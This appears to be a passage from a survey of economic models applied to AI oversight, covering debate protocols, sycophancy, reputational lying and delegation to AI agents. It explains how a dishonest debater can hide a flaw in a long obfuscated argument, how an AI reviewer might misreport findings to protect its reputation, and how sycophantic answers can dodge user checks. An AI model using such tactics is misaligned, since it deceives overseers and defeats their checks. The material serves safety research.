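In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) tested whether people can see through needless complexity. A sender learned a number from 1 to 10 and had to report it truthfully, but could present it as a single number or as a string of up to 20 numbers for the receiver to add up. As in their experiment on silence, senders wanted high guesses and receivers wanted accurate ones. After each round, both learned the true number and the receiver's guess.

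Senders used five or fewer numbers less than half the time. With experience, they came to use short reports when the true number was 8 or more and reports of at least 15 numbers when it was 3 or less. For true numbers in between, they used these long reports about a third of the time. In earlier experiments where senders could stay silent, repeated feedback eventually brought them close to full disclosure. Feedback did not have that effect here, because receivers kept guessing too high when the true number was low or in the middle.

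The receivers understood that senders used long reports to hide low numbers, but they overrated their own arithmetic. A receiver who trusts her sum doesn't lower her guess enough to allow for the chance that she added wrong and the long report is hiding a low number. The published version, Jin, Luca and Martin (2022), concludes more cautiously that the mistakes could come from either overconfidence or naivety about senders. If overconfidence is the cause, warning a judge that debaters use complexity strategically would not help much.

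An opponent who wanted a low guess could help by writing out the running totals for the receiver to check one at a time. Competing sellers have less reason to help buyers this way. In the laboratory markets of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Price Complexity in Laboratory Markets* (2024), complex pricing raised the prices that buyers paid. More competition generally reduced the harm but did not eliminate it.

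### Counterarguments that destroy information

Even directly opposed speakers can leave an audience ignorant if one can damage the information that the other provides. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2024), in *Constructive versus toxic argumentation in debates*, model an accuser and a respondent who compete for public support. Before anyone knows the state, each commits to a way of providing information, as in Bayesian persuasion. In a constructive debate, the respondent can only add to what the accuser reveals, while in a toxic debate the respondent can only blur it, and the public sees only the blurred version.

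If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the constructive debate reveals the whole truth, as it did when the prosecutor and the defense could both commission tests, while the toxic debate reveals nothing. In the toxic debate, the accuser can keep the public ignorant by revealing nothing, and the respondent can do so by blurring everything, so neither will accept a lower payoff than it would get from an ignorant public. Because their payoffs add up to a constant, neither can get more than that either. Both debates reveal the same amount whatever the public believed beforehand.

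The transcript of an AI debate preserves both sides' statements, so a debater can bury the opponent's evidence or distract the judge from it, but cannot replace it with a blurred version. The supervisor can also forbid such tactics, since whoever designs a training procedure already has that power. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk are wary of giving a government the same power over political debate.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

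A shop that obfuscates its price knows what the price is, but Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, describe a form of obfuscation in which the speaker doesn't know the hidden fact either. They had people debate physics problems. They wanted judges who could reason well but knew less physics than the debaters, so they chose people who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

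Dishonest debaters first used familiar tricks, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters dodged questions, so the new rules made each side state explicit claims and then argue about one of them. Others made vague statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the rules added cross-examination. A human debater can't be copied, so a teammate who had read only up to the disputed statement could answer instead. The opponent could then show the judge any inconsistency in the answers.

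But a dishonest debater could still build an obfuscated argument, which has many clear, plausible steps, nearly all of them true, and a fatal error that neither side can locate. Cross-examination exposes debaters who change their story, but this debater tells a consistent story and can answer any question about it.

Barnes and Christiano describe a way to construct such arguments. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim F. He picks a related claim A that seems equally likely to be true or false, and asserts both that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is true, it can't imply F. If A is false, only the first assertion is false, because in formal logic a false claim implies anything. Neither debater knows which assertion is false. He then defends each assertion in the same way, which gives him four steps, then eight. After ten rounds, he has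 1,024 steps, and exactly one is false.

In the earlier dispute about counting primes, the judge could find the error because Alice knew the correct count at every halfway point. Here, the honest debater has to guess which half contains the error at each step, and would guess right every time in only one debate out of 1,024. She may still be certain that F is false. For example, a quick test can show that a large number is not prime without finding its factors. If a dishonest debater claims that the number has no factor below some point and none above it, she knows that one of the claims is false. But if she could always tell which one, she could factor the number, which may be infeasible.

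If a judge has time to check ten steps of a 1,000-step argument with one false step, choosing them at random gives her a 1% chance of finding the flaw, as in the password example. To have a 95% chance, she would have to check 950 steps.

An opponent who knows where the flaw is can name the step, and the judge needs to check only that one. An opponent who can narrow it down to 100 steps raises the judge's chance of finding it to 10%. But an opponent who knows only that the conclusion is wrong can't improve on the judge's random checks. That opponent can insist that there is an error somewhere, but a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument. If the judge accepts this objection, every long argument loses. If she ignores it, obfuscated arguments win 99% of the time.

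Honest arguments in the physics debates looked much like obfuscated ones. In two of the debates, the debaters had written out about 30 claims with less than half of the argument complete. To favor the honest side on a single claim, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of it. Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with examples but do not measure how often the tactic works. They also note that its value is less clear in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater has easier tricks.

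Heavy penalties would not solve the problem. Under the earlier audit formula, deterring a lie that has a 1% chance of detection requires a penalty of at least 99 times the gain from lying. An honest debater who made one mistake in a long argument would face the same penalty.

### Simpler formats and charges for complexity

| Source of confusion | Who is confused | Would more effort cure it? | Would a rival gain by clarifying? |
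|---|---|---|---|
| Slow shops | Buyers who have seen only one price | Yes, but the time costs more than it saves | No, since buyers can't tell in advance which shop is quick |
| Complicated prices across a market | Buyers who give up on comparing | Yes, at a cost | No, since the confusion keeps every firm's prices high |
| Hidden fees | Inattentive buyers | Yes, easily | No, if enough buyers are inattentive |
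| Complicated reports | Receivers who misjudge them | Yes | Yes, if it wants a lower guess |
| Toxic counterarguments | The audience | No, because it never sees the original evidence | Yes, if the truth favors it, but the blurring comes last |
| Obfuscated arguments | The judge and both debaters | Only an infeasible amount | Yes, but it can't find the flaw |

One market remedy is a simpler format. Jin and colleagues mention the standard forms that US lenders must give mortgage borrowers. Buyers can also put pressure on sellers by considering only the offers that are easiest to compare. *Spurious complexity and common standards in markets for consumer goods* (Gaudeul and Sugden, 2009) models how this makes needless complexity less useful to sellers.

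These remedies work because the seller knows the price and could usually state it simply, so buyers have reason to distrust a seller who doesn't. In debate, rules that require short, explicit claims work against evasion for the same reason, but they don't stop obfuscated arguments, because each of the 1,024 steps can be short and clear.

A judge who can check 10 steps could refuse any argument longer than 20 steps, and would then catch a single flaw at least half the time. But she would also reject every true conclusion that needs a longer argument. A penalty for each extra step has the same drawback unless the honest side can usually find a shorter argument than the dishonest one.

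### Betting against an estimate

Prover-estimator debate tries to solve the problem by changing who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true, and Alice must then show that his probabilities are wrong. The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* has six steps:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. The more likely Bob considers her answer, the larger her initial reward.
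2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the question into a few smaller ones whose answers would settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for each possible combination of answers to the smaller questions.
4. These probabilities imply a new probability for the larger question. If it differs from Bob's earlier one in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference on average and Bob loses it. If it differs in the other direction, she loses and Bob gains.
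5. Alice picks one of the smaller questions, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with it. The stakes rise each time.
6. When the question is small enough, a human answers it, and Alice and Bob settle their last bet by that answer.

Suppose Alice claims that all 1,000 steps of an argument are correct. Bob knows that one step is wrong, so he gives her claim a probability of 0, but neither of them knows which step it is. Alice divides the argument into ten blocks of 100 steps. Bob says that exactly one block contains the error and that each block is equally likely to contain it, so each has a 90% chance of being correct. These answers are consistent with the 0 he gave before.

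Alice picks a block and divides it again. Bob gives 99% for each block of ten steps and then 99.9% for each single step. A human then checks the step Alice picked. If she bet that 99.9% was too low, then before adjusting for the stakes, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other case. On average she gains nothing, so Bob has defeated the argument without finding the error. As in Shin's arbitration model, the rule works by placing the burden of proof, here on Alice.

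Real arguments are less symmetrical, so Bob needs probabilities that Alice can't profitably bet against. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that such probabilities exist, whatever strategy Alice uses. The proof starts with Bob considering all combinations of answers equally likely. If Alice has a way of betting that beats him by more than a small margin on average, the proof shifts his probabilities to make it less profitable. After a limited number of these corrections, no way of betting beats him by more than that margin on average.

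This Bob is built from Alice's own abilities, so he does not need to solve problems far beyond her. But each correction requires the true answers, so the proof shows only that he exists, and training still has to find him. The bound on his computation also grows roughly eightfold with each extra part in a split, so with ten parts it includes a factor of about a billion.

### Arguments that depend on every step

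Now suppose that all 1,000 steps are correct and Alice knows it. Bob can give the same probabilities as before. Alice bets that 99.9% is too low, and the human confirms the step, but she gains only 0.001, which is barely more than she earns for a false claim.

To rule out such cases, the protocol requires *stability*. Suppose Bob's probability for each part of an argument is off by at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if his resulting probability for its conclusion is off by at most ρε, for any ε. In the example, Bob was off by 10% on each of the ten blocks and by 100% on the conclusion, so ρ is 10.

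An argument with independent support can be more stable. In the earlier example of a claim that most papers support, overturning a two-thirds majority required errors in about a quarter of the favorable papers. Bob must be off by about 25% on each favorable paper to be off by 100% on the conclusion, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one error is enough to overturn the majority, and ρ is 50.

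With d rounds of splitting, training needs roughly ρ^d debates to get a useful signal:

| Argument | ρ | Debates needed with three rounds of splitting at this ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of papers support the claim | 4 | 64 |
| All ten parts must be true | 10 | 1,000 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 50 | 125,000 |

Arguments that depend on long mathematical proofs or narrow majorities therefore do badly. An AI system that knows a true conclusion but can justify it only with such an argument will lose, even if it could answer every smaller question correctly. But it needs only one stable argument to win. Unstable arguments for false claims still lose, so the protocol errs on the side of rejecting claims. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests requiring machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and using prover-estimator debate for the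 rest.

The first version, from 2025, defined stability using the probability of each part given the others, and its main theorem contained an error. The corrected version, from July 2026, uses the probability of each part on its own, as above.

The main guarantee concerns a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. Alice commits first because Bob's probabilities have to withstand the particular bets she makes. The supervisor fixes the scoring rule before either player chooses a strategy.

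The theorem assumes that Alice can correctly answer every smaller question that might come up and that her argument is stable. Each assumption may fail on at most a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. In every approximate equilibrium of this kind, she then answers more than 1 − 5ε of the original questions correctly. To guarantee 95% accuracy with three rounds, each assumption may fail on at most one question in 25,600 if ρ = 4, or one in a million if ρ = 10.

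If Alice can't meet these conditions, her average reward against a strong enough Bob falls below a known level, so the supervisor can see that training has failed. But if training produces a Bob who overlooks doubtful steps, Alice can earn a high reward for false claims, and the supervisor will see no warning.

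## Advisers who want to look good: reputation models and sycophancy

Shops that obfuscate and debaters defending false claims want a particular sale or verdict. An adviser may care less about today's decision than about what the judge will think of the adviser afterward. Her opinion determines whether she listens to it again and, if the adviser is an AI system in training, how training changes its behavior. Economists have modeled advisers who want to match the opinion of whoever grades them, to look unbiased, or to look well informed. Each of these motives can lead an adviser to distort what it knows, and each calls for a different remedy.

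### Agreeing with the grader

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) studies workers whose bosses evaluate them subjectively. In the model, as the blog post *Why Yes Men* summarizes it, an employee works to estimate a number, and the boss has her own rougher estimate. If nobody ever learns the true number, the boss can reward effort only by comparing the employee's estimate with hers.

Rewarding an adviser for agreeing with his evaluator does no harm as long as he can't tell what she thinks. Suppose a rater grades yes-or-no answers by her own opinion, which is right 70% of the time, and an AI model is right 90% of the time. Yes and no are equally likely to be correct, and the rater and the model make mistakes independently. If the model answers honestly, she agrees with it 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the time, so honesty is its best strategy even though she knows less than it does.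 But if her question reveals her opinion, the model can get her approval every time by repeating it. Even if her question doesn't reveal her opinion, the model can sometimes guess it. If 80% of raters share a popular misconception, repeating that misconception gets approval 80% of the time.

Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. A developer can't copy Prendergast's solution, because a model learns nothing from a constant reward.

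The usual account of sycophancy in language models, in which a model shifts its answer toward what the user already believes, resembles the yes-man model. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that five AI assistants moved their answers toward users' stated views, and attributed this partly to human raters preferring agreement. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, note that OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic model update and partly blamed the weight it had given to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

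More recent evidence suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weaker than this account implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people chose between AI responses. An AI grader scored how much each response agreed with the user.

| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less |
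|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Some of this preference is harmless, because it also appears when the user is right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable response had a 23-point advantage in Chatbot Arena but a 2-point disadvantage in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries and took part in a project about diverse values.

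Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for other sources of sycophancy. They trained a small model against AI judges whose instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained against judges told to play those values down. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question had a larger effect, about 7 points on average across 14 models. The yes-man model would predict this if training taught the AI models to use hints about what a rater thinks, but the experiment did not test where the tendency came from.

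Measurements of sycophancy are hard to compare. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found five methods in use, from giving the user a persona to asking the model "Are you sure?" None of the studies it reviewed measured whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic.

### Avoiding what a biased adviser would say

An adviser may lie even if it wants exactly what the listener wants. The main example in *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) is a social scientist advising a policymaker. She is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad way to address racism. Racists also oppose affirmative action, so if she says what she thinks, the policymaker will suspect her of racism and discount her advice on other questions. She may therefore recommend a policy she believes is mistaken so that he will listen to her later.

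The same problem can arise with AI code reviewers. Suppose a reviewer reports to a manager on two programs, one after the other. Each program is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the reviewer's private finding is right three times in four. The manager releases each program to a share of users equal to the probability she assigns to its being safe, and afterward she learns whether it was. Half of all reviewers are aligned, meaning they want her to make accurate decisions. The other half are biased and always want the widest possible release.

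After the second program, reputation no longer matters. An aligned reviewer reports its finding, and a biased one says "safe" regardless. If λ is the manager's probability that the reviewer is aligned, then

P(safe | "safe") = (1 − λ/4) / (2 − λ)

This is 58% when λ is 1/2 and 75% when λ is 1. An aligned reviewer therefore wants a good reputation, because the manager then makes better use of what it tells her.

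Now suppose that aligned reviewers are also honest about the first program. If biased reviewers care equally about both releases, they do best by saying "safe" both times. The manager then updates her belief about the reviewer as follows:

| Report on the first program | What she later learns | Probability that the reviewer is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" | Either result | 100% |
| "Safe" | The program was safe | 43% |
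| "Safe" | The program was unsafe | 20% |

A reviewer who says "safe" loses reputation even when the program is safe. A biased reviewer calls every safe program safe, while an honest one calls only three quarters of them safe, so a correct "safe" slightly raises the chance that the reviewer is biased.

If an aligned reviewer finds that the first program is safe, saying so lowers the manager's expected squared error on that program by 0.22. Calling the program unsafe instead would show the manager that the reviewer is aligned and lower her expected error on the second program by 0.019. The reviewer therefore gains by lying if the second decision matters more than about 12 times as much as the first.

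Once aligned reviewers sometimes call safe programs unsafe, the manager gives less weight to the word "unsafe," so using it falsely does less damage and lying becomes easier. Morris proves that if the second decision is important enough, the first report carries no information at all, because aligned reviewers want so strongly to distinguish themselves from biased ones that they no longer can.

Tracking reputations can still help the manager, because biased reviewers may behave better to protect their reputations and she may learn whom to trust. If aligned reviewers stay honest, she gains from both effects. If they don't, she could do better by having another manager who hasn't seen the first report handle the second program.

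An AI system that concludes that a safety restriction is unnecessary could face this problem, since a misaligned system would say the same. If its overseers held such statements against it and it cared about its future influence, it would have a reason to keep quiet. Hard evidence would remove the problem, because the system could prove what it had found. Training the system to value honesty for its own sake might also remove it. Morris's result also depends on the bias having a known direction. If biased advisers wanted the wrong decision in every state, honest reports would never make an adviser look biased.

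### Looking well informed

*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that wanting a reputation for accuracy often discourages honesty, even when the listener later learns the truth.

Suppose a user thinks the answer to a question is 80% likely to be yes. An expert has evidence that is right 70% of the time, and this time the evidence points to no. By Bayes' rule, yes is still 63% likely. If the user takes reports at face value and later checks them, the expert looks best if its answer proves right, so it says "yes." It would also have said "yes" if its evidence had pointed that way, so the user learns nothing. With evidence that is right 70% of the time, honesty is possible only if the user's initial belief is between 30% and 70%.

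When the evidence can take a continuous range of values, complete honesty is impossible for almost all initial beliefs and preferences. An expert can often give only a rough report, such as whether the answer is above or below what the user expects. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's main examples, experts are tempted to shade their reports toward the expected answer, because an extreme report looks like it came from bad evidence. In their laboratory study *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani confirmed that people reported more truthfully when the answer was more uncertain, but they also found behavior that the theory did not predict.

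The temptation can reverse if experts know how good their evidence is. An expert with better evidence relies on it more and moves further from what everyone already believed. So if the listener expects experts to report their best estimates, an answer far from the common belief suggests ability, and experts want to exaggerate.

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) found another reason to conform, as Cheng and Reshidi explain. Suppose again that yes is 80% likely. A perfectly informed source says "yes" 80% of the time, while an honest source that is right 70% of the time says it only 62% of the time. An answer that matches the user's belief is therefore evidence of quality even before anyone learns the truth.

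### When users check only what surprises them

Cheng and Reshidi ask whether a company that wants its AI to look reliable would make it sycophantic even if users did not reward agreement. They assume that the answer to a user's question is a number and that everyone's uncertainty follows a bell curve.

Suppose a user expects a project to take 10 weeks, with a standard deviation of one week. An AI model receives a noisy signal of the true duration and combines it with her expectation. If the model were as precise as the company advertises, it would put a weight of 0.97 on the signal. On her topic, its signal is noisier, so the correct weight is only 0.3. If the signal is 12 weeks, the model's honest estimate is 10.6 weeks, while a model as precise as advertised would answer 11.94.

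The user doesn't know whether she has the advertised model or one that is less precise on her topic. The company fixes in advance how the less precise model turns its estimates into answers, and she knows this policy. The company wants to maximize her final confidence that she has the advertised model, measured in log odds.

Let t be the distance between the model's honest estimate and her expectation, and r the distance between its answer and her expectation. She checks the answer with probability α(|r|), which may depend on how surprising it is, and a check reveals the truth. The company then minimizes

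D(answers ‖ advertised answers) + D₀ × E[α(|r|)] + E[α(|r|)(r − t)²] / (2v)

where v is the variance of the truth around the advertised model's answers.

- The first term measures how much the distribution of the model's answers differs from the advertised model's. Honest answers cluster too closely around what users expect, which counts against the model even if nobody checks.
- The second is the cost of being less precise. Each check of an honest answer lowers the user's log odds by D₀ on average, because the truth tends to lie further from the answer than it would with the advertised model.
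- The third is the extra cost of distortion, since moving an answer away from the honest estimate tends to move it further from the truth.

If the user checks every answer with the same probability, the second term is constant. The company does best by multiplying every t by a factor greater than 1:

| Share of answers she checks | Factor | Answer when the honest estimate is 10.6 weeks |
|---|---|---|
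| None | 1.80 | 11.08 |
| A quarter | 1.19 | 10.71 |
| All | 1.06 | 10.64 |

The model still exaggerates somewhat even if she checks constantly, because it loses almost nothing when she checks a very small exaggeration, yet that exaggeration makes its answers look noticeably more like the advertised model's.

If she checks surprising answers more often, the second term favors answers close to her expectation. When the advertised model is nearly perfect, the company chooses each answer to minimize the chance of a check multiplied by the expected squared error it would reveal. Suppose she expects 10 weeks, and checks 10% of answers that match her expectation and 10 percentage points more for each week of difference. If the honest estimate is 11 weeks, that answer is checked 20% of the time and has an expected squared error of 0.70, for a product of 0.140. Answering 10.8 weeks lowers the chance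 of a check to 18% and raises the expected squared error only to 0.74, for a product of 0.133. The company therefore prefers the sycophantic answer, even though the user would not have minded hearing 11.

Cheng and Reshidi calculate the model's best policy when a user almost never checks expected answers and checks about a quarter of very surprising ones. With weights of 0.97 and 0.3, the model is sycophantic about 85% of the time and exaggerates the rest. They prove that sycophancy must appear if the rate of checking rises steeply enough as answers get more surprising. With these weights, even a user who checks 90% of expected answers and all surprising ones can cause sycophancy.

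If users check surprising answers more often, a high enough advertised precision guarantees sycophancy, because it makes each check more damaging. D₀ is 9.6 in this example. If the advertised weight is 0.5, D₀ is only 0.03, and Cheng and Reshidi's condition for guaranteed sycophancy fails under every checking rule. A wider gap between advertised and actual precision does not always mean more sycophancy. As the model's actual precision falls toward zero, its honest estimates bunch around the user's expectation, and the company exaggerates most of them so that the answers look like the advertised model's. Sycophancy also fades on topics where the model is nearly as precise as advertised. This could explain a finding they cite from Çelebi and colleagues (2026), that models adopted wrong answers from self-described experts more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. Another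 possible explanation is that a model that is less sure about law has a better reason to defer to an expert.

No pattern of checking makes the model honest. But its answers keep the same order as its honest estimates, so a user who knew its true precision could work backward from each answer to the estimate behind it. Real users rarely know either the model's precision or its policy. Developers could unintentionally create the same incentive if raters check only the answers that surprise them and mark down the errors they find.

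### An expert and a quack

*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion by having two speakers compete. Its main application is to chatbots whose answers a human compares during training.

Suppose the answer to a question is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. One chatbot, the expert, has looked up the answer, and the other, the quack, has no information. The judge doesn't know which is which, but she has an estimate that is equally likely to be off by any amount up to 25 in either direction, so she can rule out any answer more than 25 away from it. She wants to choose the expert, and each chatbot wants to be chosen.

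In the best equilibrium for the judge, the expert tells the truth and the quack picks a number at random. The judge rules out the quack's number 58% of the time and then knows the true answer. Otherwise both answers are plausible and equally likely to be true, so she chooses the expert 79% of the time overall. If her own estimate could be off by up to 50, she would still choose correctly two thirds of the time.

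How she breaks ties doesn't affect her accuracy as long as the quack answers at random, but it determines whether the quack is willing to do so. Answers near the middle of the range are more often plausible. If she tosses a coin whenever both answers are plausible, the quack does best by always saying 50. To prevent this, she has to favor the more extreme answer in a tie:

| Quack's answer | Chance that it is plausible | Chance of winning if she tosses a coin | How often she must choose it when plausible | Resulting chance of winning |
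|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 25% | 42% | 21% |
| 25 or 75 | 44% | 22% | 48% | 21% |
| 0 or 100 | 25% | 13% | 83% | 21% |

Every answer now gives the quack the same chance of winning, so it may as well answer at random. The expert faces a similar opponent but knows the answer that the judge will never rule out, so it tells the truth. With a coin toss, this equilibrium breaks down. If the quack always said 50, the judge would learn to treat 50 as a sign of a quack, and the quack would have to change its answer again.

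The judge must not favor extreme answers too strongly. If she always chose the more extreme of two plausible answers while the expert stayed honest, the quack could win 25% of the time by avoiding every number between 25 and 75.

Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other procedure identifies the expert more often, not even a longer debate or a rule the judge commits to in advance. If the judge's own estimate is always within 12.5 of the truth, she is worse off when the chatbots answer in turn and the second sees the first's answer.

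The model also predicts how hallucinations, here the quack's invented answers, are distributed. In the basic version, they have the same distribution as true answers. They move toward what the judge expects if true answers cluster tightly enough around the middle, or if she already trusts one chatbot more. For example, if she thinks the first chatbot is 60% likely to be the expert, it will invent answers only between about 17 and 83, while the less trusted chatbot will still use the whole range. Researchers could test this by changing which system's name they show to raters.

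### Comparing answers in training

Ottaviani and Sørensen's experts distort their reports while Hörner and Onuchic's expert does not, largely because their rewards differ. If the reward is the judge's belief in a speaker's ability, two equally credible speakers must receive the same reward. The judge has more freedom when speakers are rewarded for being chosen, because she can favor one of two equally credible speakers without being worse off. She can then offset the advantage a speaker gets from giving the answer she expects. Ottaviani and Sørensen also consider rival experts and find that caring about relative ability changes nothing under their assumptions, but those assumptions exclude a contest in which the speaker who looks most able takes the whole reward.

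Cheng and Reshidi model a single speaker, whom the user compares with an advertised standard. They assume that a speaker who meets the standard is honest, and study how a weaker one imitates it. In both recent models, the less informed system distorts its reports. Morris's adviser instead distorts its reports because the manager doubts its aims, and being right doesn't remove that doubt.

The expert and the quack both want only to win, yet the judge learns something because she has some knowledge of her own and the quack has none. In the cheap-talk debate, her verdict could not depend on the truth. A dishonest debater who knows the truth is harder to catch, because it can choose a false answer close to the true one, and the judge's rough knowledge will rarely rule that answer out. Hörner and Onuchic's result therefore concerns identifying the better-informed system and does not show that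 debate between equally informed systems favors honesty.

These models suggest three changes for developers who train chatbots by comparing their answers. Raters should keep their own opinions out of the prompt so that the chatbot can't repeat them. They should choose at random which answers to check, which removes the advantage of unsurprising answers but leaves some incentive to exaggerate. When two answers seem equally credible, raters should lean toward the less expected one.

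Raters may currently favor the more agreeable of two equally credible responses. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data, raters more often preferred the more agreeable response, although the data do not show which pairs they found equally credible. Raters should be careful in favoring less agreeable responses instead, because the right amount of favor depends on how much the rater knows and how the true answers vary, and too much rewards extreme guesses.

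The tie-breaking rule also requires one chatbot to know everything the other knows and more. If each has some independent evidence, Hörner and Onuchic's proof of honesty doesn't hold. Developers often compare two answers from the same model, so there may be no better-informed speaker for the rater to find.

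## Taking advice or handing over the decision

An overseer who cannot rely on an AI system's advice can still use the system's information by letting it act. For example, she can let a coding agent edit files without her approval. She no longer has to interpret advice, but the system's bias now affects the decision directly. Economists have worked out when such delegation is better than taking advice.

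### Losing control or losing information

Holmström (1984), in *On the Theory of Delegation*, studied a principal who chooses a set of permitted actions and lets a better-informed agent pick one of them. According to the reading list *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), he showed that the principal should give the agent more discretion the more closely their preferences match.

In the earlier budget example, a project needs a share ω of the budget, the AI system wants to spend b more than that, and the manager loses the square of any error. If she lets the system decide, it spends ω + b and she loses b². If she asks for its advice instead, cheap talk tells her only which of N ranges contains ω, and her average loss is

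1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

Talk is informative only if N is at least 2. The second term is then at least b² and the first is positive, so delegation always beats informative talk here. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found more generally that a principal prefers delegation to communication unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to her uncertainty. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* finds, however, that for some biases, advice passed through an intermediary with the opposite bias does better than delegation.

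The manager can improve on full delegation by forbidding amounts above 1 − b, the same cap as in the sandbagging example. When ω is below 1 − 2b, the cap has no effect and she loses b². When ω is higher, the system spends exactly 1 − b, the midpoint of the remaining range, and she loses b²/3 on average. Her overall loss is

(1 − 2b)b² + 2b × b²/3 = b² − (4/3)b³

| Bias b | Deciding alone | Best cheap talk | Full delegation | Delegation with a cap |
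|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0833 | 0.0132 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 |
| 0.12 | 0.0833 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 | 0.0121 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.40 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 |
| 0.50 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

Talk conveys nothing once the bias reaches 0.25, but full delegation beats deciding alone until the bias is about 0.29, and capped delegation helps until it is 0.5. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) credits Holmström with proving that no other set of permitted actions does better than capped delegation in this case. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that a single range of permitted actions is also best in other settings if preferences are sufficiently aligned.

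Combining decisions can make even a very biased system useful. Suppose the system is biased toward overspending by the same amount on each of two projects, and the manager fixes the total at 1 but lets the system divide it. More for one project means less for the other, so the biases cancel out. Her average loss per project is 0.042 however large the bias, half of what it would be if she decided alone. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) finds that in a two-decision example with a bias of 2/3, the best set of permitted actions is a line, as it is here.

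### Approving each action

Many AI agents ask a person to approve their actions, which gives her a veto. Dessein found that a principal who keeps a veto is usually worse off than one who delegates fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

Suppose the manager must either approve the system's proposal or spend a default amount of 0.50, and the bias is 0.12. If she took a proposal of 0.74 to mean that the project needs 0.62, she would approve it. But then the system would also propose 0.74 for projects that need anything from 0.50 to 0.62. Those projects need 0.56 on average, which is closer to the default than to 0.74, so she would do better to reject the proposal. In one equilibrium, she approves nothing between 0.50 and 0.98. If a project needs 0.70, the system proposes 0.98 and she approves it. Her average loss is 0.024, compared with 0.014 if she had no veto.

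The result depends on the default. If a rejection led to spending of 0.88, she would approve every proposal below that amount and reject every proposal above it, and would do as well as with the best cap. Hu and Lei (2022), in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, note that Mylovanov (2008) proved this equivalence for a principal who can choose the default. They also cite Marino (2007), who found that a veto is better than full delegation under different assumptions. For an AI agent, the default is whatever happens when the person declines an action. If the default is that nothing happens, and that is bad for her, she will approve actions she dislikes.

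### Unknown biases and unforeseen actions

These comparisons assume that the manager knows the bias. If she sets the cap at 0.88 because she thinks the bias is 0.12, but it is really 0.40, she loses 0.099 on average. She would lose only 0.083 by deciding alone.

People may wrongly assume that an AI would choose as they would. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to make choices involving risk, patience, generosity and strategy, and then to predict what the language model GPT-4o would choose for a user. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to the model's. People also tended to predict that the model would choose as they had, and those with more experience of AI were no more accurate. Newer models may choose more as people expect, but He and colleagues expect people to keep projecting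 their own preferences onto AI.

They also show that improving alignment can hurt people who overestimate it. Suppose a manager always thinks the bias is half as large as it is, and she can only delegate fully or decide alone. If the true bias is 0.6, she thinks it is 0.3 and expects to lose 0.09 by delegating, so she decides alone and loses 0.083. If developers reduce the bias to 0.5, she thinks it is 0.25 and delegates, and her loss rises to 0.25.

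The budget example also has no catastrophic actions. With a bias of 0.12, full delegation reduces the manager's average loss by 0.069 per decision compared with deciding alone. A one in 1,000 chance of the system causing a loss of 69 would cancel this benefit. She could forbid the harmful action if she had thought of it, but a capable AI agent may find actions she hasn't considered.

*Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers a principal who doesn't know how likely each state is. Any action she permits may harm her in a state where the agent wants to take it. The best rule protects a default action by forbidding the actions just above it, and allows discretion only beyond that gap, within randomly set limits.

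### Limiting what the AI knows

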